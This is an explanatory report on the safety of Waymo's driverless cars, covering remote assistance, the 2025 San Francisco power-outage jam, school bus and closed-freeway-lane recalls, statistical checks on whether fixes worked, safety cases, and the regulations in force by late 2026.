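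Sometimes a driverless car has to stop where it is, then move and stop again elsewhere. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant later directed it to the curb. The child reported minor injuries. Stopping at once was sensible because the child's next movements were unpredictable, and someone needed to check that the way was clear before the car moved to the curb.

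### Remote assistance

Operators describe their remote helpers as advisers. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The helpers do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an available helper responds, and the software decides whether to use the response. Helpers do tasks such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or suggesting a path round an obstacle. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before a helper responds.

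May Mobility's helpers can likewise only suggest or approve a manoeuvre. Tesla's helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often helpers step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on their help.

Koopman considers remote assistants essential to robotaxi safety and sets four conditions for relying on them.

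A helper can respond only if the car detects that it needs help and sends a request. In the base-rate example, the car sends no request in the five out of 100 unfamiliar situations that the detector misses.

**The helper has to understand the scene.** Live video may not be enough. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian lying on the ground. The car may have hit the pedestrian, or the pedestrian may have tripped. The helper may need to watch video of the previous minute, or find out whether something is under the car.

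**The helper needs the time and the means to act.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds. Markey's office worries about the transmission delay, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The delay matters for remote driving, but an extra tenth of a second is trivial when a stationary car is waiting for a person to study the scene. Being unable to move the car can be a bigger problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, according to a San Francisco fire official, remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

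**The helper has to decide correctly.** On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

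The Austin car had stopped correctly, and the human helper's answer made it less safe. Waymo's software can reject a helper's advice but did not do so in this case. The helper was in Michigan, so the company's use of helpers in the Philippines, which Markey's office criticises, does not explain the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people at the scene did no better.

One remedy is to require more evidence for a risky answer than for a cautious one. A single helper could tell the car to stay stopped, but two would have to agree before it passed a possible school bus. If each helper is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. Both would be wrong more often than that if they saw the same unclear video.

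Remote assistance works only if all four conditions hold at once. If they hold in 95%, 98%, 95% and 99% of unfamiliar situations, independently of each other, it works in about 88% of them. The car needs a tolerable fallback for the remaining 12%.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, so a single dark light was a familiar situation. But the cars sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant and waited for the answer before proceeding.

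The timeline below combines two accounts filed with the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). One is from Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights are dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
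| 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for help far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a stopped Waymo blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
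| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so KQED and the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, are counting stops when they report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, about 64.

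Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a different dark signal, over three-quarters of the crossings would have happened without a long stop. That is not good enough for a whole fleet. As Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, if 98% of 1,000 cars do the right thing, 20 are still in trouble.

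Waymo's and the city's accounts differ in places. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal, but city dispatchers were already calling Waymo's emergency hotline from about 3 pm. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. Even the city's count is probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

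By 8 pm, dispatchers had made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

### How the queue grew

An invented example shows why a fleet can cope for hours and then jam. Suppose 40 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 80 a minute. Each car drives for three minutes before it reaches a dark signal and asks for help. With up to 280 cars, every request gets an answer in about 30 seconds. With 600 cars, each car gets an answer only once every 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes, so it drives for three minutes and then waits for four and a half.

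Doubling the number of helpers would cut the wait to 45 seconds. Limiting each car to one request in 15 minutes would cut it to 30 seconds with no extra staff, so the confirmation rule was a large part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced the rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

Some cars at these junctions stayed where they were until a helper replied, which also weakens Waymo's description of remote assistance as optional advice. That description may still be accurate for most requests.

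Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, since the company could have suspended service earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo managers said they had wanted riders to finish their trips and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic (The Voice of San Francisco). But the software contributed by making cars wait in the road. Some stopped robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car separately.

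In an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, city dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Preparing for the next surge

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often. Both measures address the cause of the queue. At the hearing, the company would not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, or commit to linking its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

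San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman proposes a full rehearsal on the streets, like the one that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can reveal ordinary mistakes that a simulation would probably leave out, such as a wrong phone number.

The CPUC asked Waymo for more information about its procedures for major disruptions, then in August 2026 approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review, because another state agency decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. The approval is therefore little evidence that the new procedures would work in another emergency.

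In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). An alert that counts only questions about dark traffic lights would not detect a flood. An alert that counts all cars stopped unexpectedly in one area would detect both problems, as well as others that nobody has listed.

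## Checking whether a fix has worked

After a surprise, developers usually change the system to cope better next time. Waymo did this in 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses, and in 2026 after they drove into closed freeway lanes. More incidents followed both fixes. The fixes may still have helped, because the same kind of incident can have several causes and a fix may remove only one of them. Finding out requires comparing failure rates before and after the change.

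### The repair cycle

A careful repair has seven steps:

1. Detect the problem, from near misses as well as crashes.
2. Contain it, for example by keeping cars out of the setting until a repair is ready.
3. Find the general class of situation behind the event.
4. Change the system.
5. Test the change on the original event, on variations of it, and on situations the cars already handled well.
6. Release the change to part of the fleet, then to the rest.
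7. Measure the failure rate again.

The third step involves the most judgement. Suppose a car drives between two cones into a closed lane. Engineers could define the class as this particular closure, any lane closed by cones, any closed lane, or any place where someone has told traffic not to go. Fixing the system for a narrow class is quick, but the next closure may fall outside that class. The widest class also includes police officers holding back traffic, so one change is unlikely to cover every case in it.

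Releasing a change in stages limits the damage from a bad update. It also lets engineers compare updated cars with the others over the same weeks, so school holidays or a busy season for roadworks affect both groups equally. But the other cars keep the fault for longer.

### Leading indicators and thresholds for stopping

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before anyone gets hurt. For school buses, it could be how often a car starts moving while the bus's stop arm is still out, whether or not a child is nearby. For closed lanes, it could be how often cars change lanes late or request remote help near roadworks. These events are much more common than injuries, so a change in their rate becomes visible sooner. But a lower rate can be misleading, since a fix might remove the harmless early starts and leave the dangerous ones.

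Developers also need to decide in advance what level of an indicator should stop operation. Suppose a fleet normally has two early starts a week. By chance alone, it would have seven or more about once in 220 weeks, so seven is a reasonable threshold. If the true rate rose to eight a week, the fleet would have a 69% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week. If the rate only doubled to four, reaching it would take nine weeks on average. A lower threshold that starts an investigation, without stopping the cars, helps catch smaller increases.

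For some hazards, such as a car driving at speed through a lane where people are working, the threshold should probably be a single event. The developer should also write down whether all driving stops or only freeway driving, and what evidence is needed to restart it. These decisions are harder to make after an incident, because stopping is expensive and each incident can look like an exception.

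### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo explains this in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

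Most of the dates below come from that filing. The January entries come from NTSB and Education Week (2026), and the last entry comes from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is out |
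| September 25 | Waymo gets the first of 12 tickets that it links to this fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | The cars receive the fix in stages; the last of the 12 tickets is from November 14 |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo's cars are again involved in school bus incidents in Austin |
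| January 23 | NTSB opens its own investigation, after the Austin school district has documented 23 violations |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo found the September 22 event through field monitoring, which means checking what cars in service have done. The event was a useful early warning because it came three days before the first ticket. But the committee didn't make its decision until 38 days after the event, and the last car received the fix 18 days after that. All 12 tickets fall within those eight weeks.

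(A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely, so every car already had the fix when the company filed the recall.)

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were loading and unloading. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would. Waymo said that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

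The district also tried to help Waymo with its software by providing a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo brought two cars. A district official said that two or three more violations followed. A session like this can record how different buses look with their lights flashing. However, the recall concerned cars that had already responded to the bus and then made a wrong decision, which more recordings would not necessarily correct.

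The violations probably had several causes. Topka noted that the district had documented 19 violations before Waymo announced the recall, but Waymo linked only 12 tickets to the fault it had fixed. The January 12 incident, in which a remote helper gave the car a wrong answer, had a different cause, so the November fix could have worked perfectly without preventing it.

The district also complained that five of its 19 violations happened after Waymo had said updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, because the release was not complete until November 17.

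### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. A month later, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones.

The software update that followed was supposed to help the car recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards and slow down if it might already be inside them. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave remote helpers more ways to assist.

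The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on July 2. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* covers the return of passengers. The account of the autumn incidents relies on Waymo's later filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

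| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo's cars enter planned roadworks in Phoenix six times |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | The cars receive new software, and freeway driving starts to resume on June 25 |
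| July 29 | Passengers can take freeway trips again, starting in Phoenix |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 17 | News of the ban becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
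| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a finished remedy |

News reports give different dates for when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, one of the incidents behind California's decision. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the incident in the previous week, which fits the November 9 entry in the federal filing. The filing is the more reliable source for that entry, although a separate event on November 5 could be among the eight earlier events.

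California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo told reporters that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The company also called its recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

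Waymo reported no collisions in any of the 11 autumn incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but this is weak evidence that the danger is low. Even if the incidents were independent, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 24% per incident, at 95% confidence.

Waymo filed a second recall on November 19 over how its cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic at intersections. This one did follow a collision, in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, the same day that one of them edged towards a gap beside highway patrol cars that were holding back freeway traffic. A fix for directions at intersections may not cover similar directions on a freeway.

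### How many encounters a repair needs

If the repaired software gets through 300 independent encounters without a failure, the failure-free bound puts its failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such encounters, the bound falls to about 0.1%. How strongly either result suggests that the fix worked depends on the failure rate before the repair. If the old software failed in 1% of encounters, it would have had only a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure, so a clean run is good evidence of improvement. With an old failure rate of 0.01%, that chance would have been 97%, and a clean run would be very weak evidence of improvement.

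California's DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones before it lifts its restriction. Engineers can't plan a test of this until someone chooses a target rate.

A fleet can collect 3,000 encounters quickly if 50 cars each pass the same roadworks 60 times, but these encounters are not independent, because the cones, signs and road layout are nearly the same on every pass. If the layout alone determines whether a car fails, the 3,000 passes amount to one test. Ten layouts with 300 passes each amount to ten tests, and if no car fails, the result rules out only a failure rate above about 26% of layouts.

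In practice, lighting, traffic and the car's position also vary, so repeat passes are worth something. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for this:

effective encounters = total encounters ÷ [1 + (passes per site − 1) × similarity]

Similarity is 0 if passes of the same site are no more alike than passes of different sites, and 1 if passes of the same site always have the same result. Suppose it is 0.2. Then 3,000 passes spread over 100 sites provide about as much evidence as 441 independent encounters, while 3,000 passes of ten sites provide about as much as 49. The bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.7% with 100 sites but 6% with ten, so visiting new sites is much more informative than revisiting old ones.

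Failures come in clusters for the same reason. If all seven cars on May 18 met the same set of cones, engineers can learn little more from the seven incidents than from one.

A period without incidents can also be misleading. If there were none between June 25 and October 1, someone who checked the freeway repair after three months could have concluded that it had worked. The later incidents could have come from more freeway driving, different closures or newer software. Some could also have involved Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the November recall covers but the June one did not.

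The next incident came only three days after the November 6 update. There had been eight incidents in the previous 37 days, or about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, there would be about a 52% chance of three days without an incident even if the update had no effect. It would take 14 days without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The incidents on November 9 show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it.

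### Comparing school bus violations before and after

NHTSA's query rests partly on the finding that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished releasing the fix. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix is much longer, and most incidents could fall in it even if the monthly rate dropped. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, with schools open for three months before the fix and nine months after it. If 55 incidents came after the fix, the rate fell from 15 a month to about six. If 95 did, the rate rose from fewer than two a month to more than ten.

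NHTSA treats the real totals as confidential. Bot Mutiny points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. However, a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

The public figures from Austin suggest some improvement. The district had documented 19 violations before Waymo announced the recall in early December, and it had issued 25 tickets by early March, which leaves about six for the later period. If the cars met equally many stopped buses in both periods, the probability of a drop at least this large by luck alone would be less than 1%. If they met only half as many in the later period, perhaps because of the winter holidays, the probability would be about 22%. The public figures do not include the number of stopped buses the cars met, so it is unclear which calculation is closer.

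Waymo says it has received no tickets since March. If Austin's winter rate of about two tickets a month had continued, the chance of no tickets in five more months of school would be about one in 22,000. Something probably improved, provided that the cars still met buses as often and the cameras on the buses still recorded violations. This is consistent with NHTSA's finding, because many of the incidents after the fix could have happened before March. But a violation leads to a ticket only if someone records and reports it, so violations could still have occurred while no tickets were issued.

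### Four kinds of remedy

Engineers can retrain a network, add a rule, restrict the map or withdraw the cars from a setting altogether.

| Remedy | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks or months | May help in similar situations that nobody listed | Can change behaviour in unrelated situations |
| Added rule | Days or weeks | Covers what the rule describes, if the car can recognise it | Can conflict with other rules |
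| Map restriction | Hours | Covers only places and times that someone has marked | Longer trips and more driving elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Covers everything in the setting, including unknown problems | Ends the service there, along with most of the encounters needed to test a repair |

Waymo's record fits these speeds fairly well. The company restricted freeway driving one day after the May incidents, but the new software took another 41 days to reach every car. The filings are unclear about how much of the software change came from retraining and how much from new rules.

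A rule that corrects one mistake can encourage the opposite one. After the school bus fix, a car gives staying stopped for a bus priority over moving out of an ambulance's way, so engineers should check that it still moves for an ambulance when no bus is loading. Similarly, a car that gives more weight to avoiding closed lanes may be slower to swerve into one when debris is in its path.

The quickest of these repairs was for floods. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo filed a recall on May 6 while still working on a permanent remedy.

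That response was quick but narrow. The restriction targeted faster roads, so it may not have applied to the San Francisco streets where several Waymos got stuck in floodwater that November. The restriction also relied on predicting where water would collect. A car that can stop safely at any deep water doesn't need that prediction, but it takes longer to develop.

Withdrawal is the safest choice if engineers do not understand the cause, but it makes the later repair harder to verify. Waymo addresses this by continuing to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist can prevent harm, but engineers must then work out from the recordings what the car would have done alone. A small test fleet will also take much longer than the full service to encounter thousands of different closures.

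### Patching one situation at a time

Waymo tried three times in 2026 to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes. It made operational changes after the Phoenix incidents, released new software in June and released another update in November. Cars still entered closed lanes after each attempt, some by passing a sign on a ramp and others by driving between cones from the next lane.

This resembles the drive, fail and fix cycle that Koopman warned about. But it does not prove that closed lanes have a heavy tail, because all the incidents could share one or two causes that Waymo had not yet found. To tell which explanation is right, engineers would need to sort the incidents by cause and check whether the later ones repeated earlier causes.

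In either case, it makes sense to protect against the hazard itself as well as each situation that leads to it. Engineers may never list every arrangement of cones, but a car can check whether it seems to be among cones and workers, then slow down and request help. Waymo included something like this in its June remedy. The effect of this safeguard would be worth measuring separately, because a car that enters a closed lane at 10 mph is much less dangerous than one that enters at 60.

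The incident counts alone cannot show whether Waymo's repairs made freeway driving safer. The spring filing lists 13 incidents and the autumn one 11. If the cars had passed 1,000 closures in spring and 10,000 in autumn, the failure rate would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.11%. If they had passed the same number in both seasons, the rate would hardly have changed. Frequent software updates also make the comparison harder, since the autumn cars may have differed from the spring cars in many other ways.

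Waymo probably has much of the necessary data. Its engineers found the school bus fault while analysing "increased rates of events", so they were already tracking how often such events happened. For the school bus query, NHTSA could publish how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they illegally passed, before and after November 17, 2025. Publishing these four numbers would not require releasing any driving logs.

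## Building and judging a safety case

After testing and repairing a system, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. A safety case records the reasons for that decision so that other people can challenge them. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

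A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the cars obey road workers' stop/slow paddles". The evidence might be 300 staged encounters without a failure. The argument is the reason that evidence supports the claim, for example that the encounters covered the district's road layouts and lighting. It depends on assumptions, for example that workers hold their paddles as the traffic manual instructs. A doubt is a reason the claim might still be false, such as a lack of tests in strong glare.

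The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, but without it even ten thousand test reports are not a safety case. It has to explain why passing those tests means that the cars will drive safely on the street.

### A short case for one district

The small robotaxi service from the earlier example drives on mapped streets at up to 35 mph in dry weather or light rain. Its developer wants to open in a new district. In a similar district next door, the service has driven 5 million miles without a human driver and had one injury crash.

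The main claim is that the risk in the new district is acceptable. To make this testable, the developer sets a limit of one injury crash per million miles and rules out continuing to operate with a known, recurring dangerous error. Five narrower claims support the main one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars stay within their operating limits or leave them safely | Tests with sudden rain and unexpected roadworks | The map is up to date | A car may detect standing water too late |
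| Every listed hazard is under control | Hazard analyses by two teams, plus track and simulator tests | The simulator reproduces the details that matter | Both teams may have underrated a hazard |
| The injury crash rate is below the limit | The record from next door | The districts are alike and the software is no worse | The record contains only one crash |
| Unlisted hazards are rare enough | A log of surprises, and tests on surprises kept out of training | Future surprises resemble past ones | The worst hazards may be too rare to appear in the log |
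| Monitoring will catch a rising risk early | Thresholds for stopping, and a rehearsal with the fire department | The log captures near misses | One fault could affect every car at once |

The numerical bound narrowly supports the claim about injury crashes. With one crash in 5 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 0.95 crashes per million miles. A second crash would have raised it to 1.26, above the limit. The developer also has to fix the mileage in advance, because choosing when to stop based on the results makes a favorable result more likely.

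### The claim that no evidence fully supports

The claim about unlisted hazards is the weakest. Suppose the log from next door contains 200 surprises, or one per 25,000 miles, and 30 of them are the only ones of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is then 15%, so the cars should meet an unseen kind about once every 167,000 miles. The developer also replays 60 surprises that the software never saw in training, and none leads to an injury. That puts the chance of injury per surprise below about 5%, with 95% confidence, which gives

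0.05 ÷ 167,000 miles ≈ 0.3 injury crashes per million miles

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the claim is about things the fleet has not met, and the 60 surprises were all things it had. Good-Turing estimates how often unseen kinds of surprise will occur, but not how much harm they will do. A single kind that occurs once in 50 million miles and injures 100 people each time would add two injuries per million miles, and it would probably not appear in the log.

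Better detection of unfamiliar objects helps, but tests cannot show that a network will detect all of them. The network can mistake a new object for a familiar one, such as deep water for a wet road, and tests with known unusual objects may not reveal this.

A safety case should therefore record this claim as partly supported and limit the damage if it is wrong. If the true rate in the new district were ten injury crashes per million miles, 20 cars driving 150 miles a day would cause about one in the first month, and a thousand cars would cause about 45 in the same time. Starting with a small fleet does not make the claim true, but it means far fewer people would be hurt before the mistake was discovered.

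### What the guides ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for whole products that operate without human supervision. The current edition, the third, dates from March 2023 and added self-driving trucks. According to UL, the standard lists topics that a safety case must address. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. If a developer claims that its cars pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses and the log records five in 10,000, the claim has failed even if nobody was hurt.

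UL 4600 does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Koopman and Widen point out that it leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case, so two developers could both conform to the standard even if their systems pose very different levels of risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, first published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. (A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes ahead of a full standard.) Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, justify the data, analyse the model's weaknesses, test it, monitor it after release and write an argument that connects all this. The document relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the rest of the vehicle and gives no general figure for an acceptable error rate.

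AMLAS, a free method that the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed instructions for a single learned component. For a pedestrian detector, its six stages would look like this:

1. Describe the detector's job in the car and the safety requirements that depend on it.
2. Turn those into requirements that engineers can measure. As Burton notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Engineers have to state the distance, how much of the person is visible, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.
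3. Show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Train the network and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Test it on data that the training team has not used.
6. Install it in the car, test it there, and check during operation that the assumptions still hold.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a template for the matching part of the argument. But AMLAS starts from existing system safety requirements. If nobody thought of hand-held stop signs when writing those requirements, the case for the sign detector could be flawless and the car could still drive into a closed lane. SACE, York's companion method for whole systems, covers the earlier steps, but engineers still have to think of the hazards.

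Burton argues that, in addition to test scores, a safety case should include targeted tests of the model's known weaknesses and evidence that safeguards catch its errors during operation. If the combined evidence is not convincing, Burton recommends narrowing what the system is allowed to do, and expects this to be necessary for many applications.

### What regulators required by late 2026

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the company's own set of procedures for managing risk. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must also conduct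 credible tests, record data and report how their vehicles perform in service. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance metric.

The UN rules for self-driving cars have two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, which would have to write it into national law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

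Papers from an October 2026 meeting, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, already identified gaps. One British paper found requirements with no matching way to assess them. Another raised the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive, a problem that arose during the San Francisco power outage. Japan asked whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions, because investigators have trouble tracing the cause of these systems' errors.

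The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and authorities audit their safety management. The EU also endorsed the UN rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for applying this standard. They were still in draft in late 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects them to go before Parliament in 2027.

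The British government decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. This reason holds for deaths, because Britain has about five road deaths per billion miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse.

The draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and responding to instructions from emergency services. Officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The weakness of this approach is that a driving test works partly because people's skills carry over to situations outside the test. A network that drives perfectly for an hour may still fail at the first hand-held stop sign, so examiners also need the safety case.

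In the United States, NHTSA can investigate defects and demand recalls, but it does not approve a driving system before release. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027. The agency is also developing binding requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA expects these to involve objective, repeatable tests. Such tests leave less room for dispute than a safety case, but developers can tune a car to pass a test they know in advance.

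### Waymo's published approach

Waymo says that its crash statistics are a check made after the fact, and that it judges readiness for release with the methods in its safety case. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò and colleagues, explains how the company organises that case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below it, Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, or the operation of the service (for example, a passenger leaving a door open).

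In this approach, engineers build safety into the software during development, predict the remaining risk before release, and then compare the prediction with what happens on the road. A separate review assesses whether the arguments and evidence are credible.

Waymo's approach to structuring a safety case is sensible, and its most valuable part is comparing predictions with results. But Waymo has published the approach, not the completed case. After its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, outsiders could not check what the company had claimed about closed lanes, what evidence it had, or whether it withdrew the claim after the first incident.

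### Two views of acceptable risk

A safety case can be perfectly argued and still use the wrong standard of safety. When Britain's Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards, everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

One view is that a fleet is acceptable if it causes fewer injuries overall than human drivers would. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. The best argument for this view is that every injury counts equally, whoever suffers it. If a fleet would prevent 200 injuries a year, a regulator who delays it by a year over a smaller fault allows 200 injuries, even though no one can tell which ones the fleet would have prevented.

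The gains can also extend to other road users. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians through June 2026, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. It reports nine compared with 65 for cyclists, and eight compared with 43 for motorcyclists. These figures do not separate out children, road workers or emergency crews.

Koopman and Widen would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. Other constraints would limit the risk shifted onto particular groups, driving that would count as negligent if a person did it, and hazards that keep recurring after the developer knows about them.

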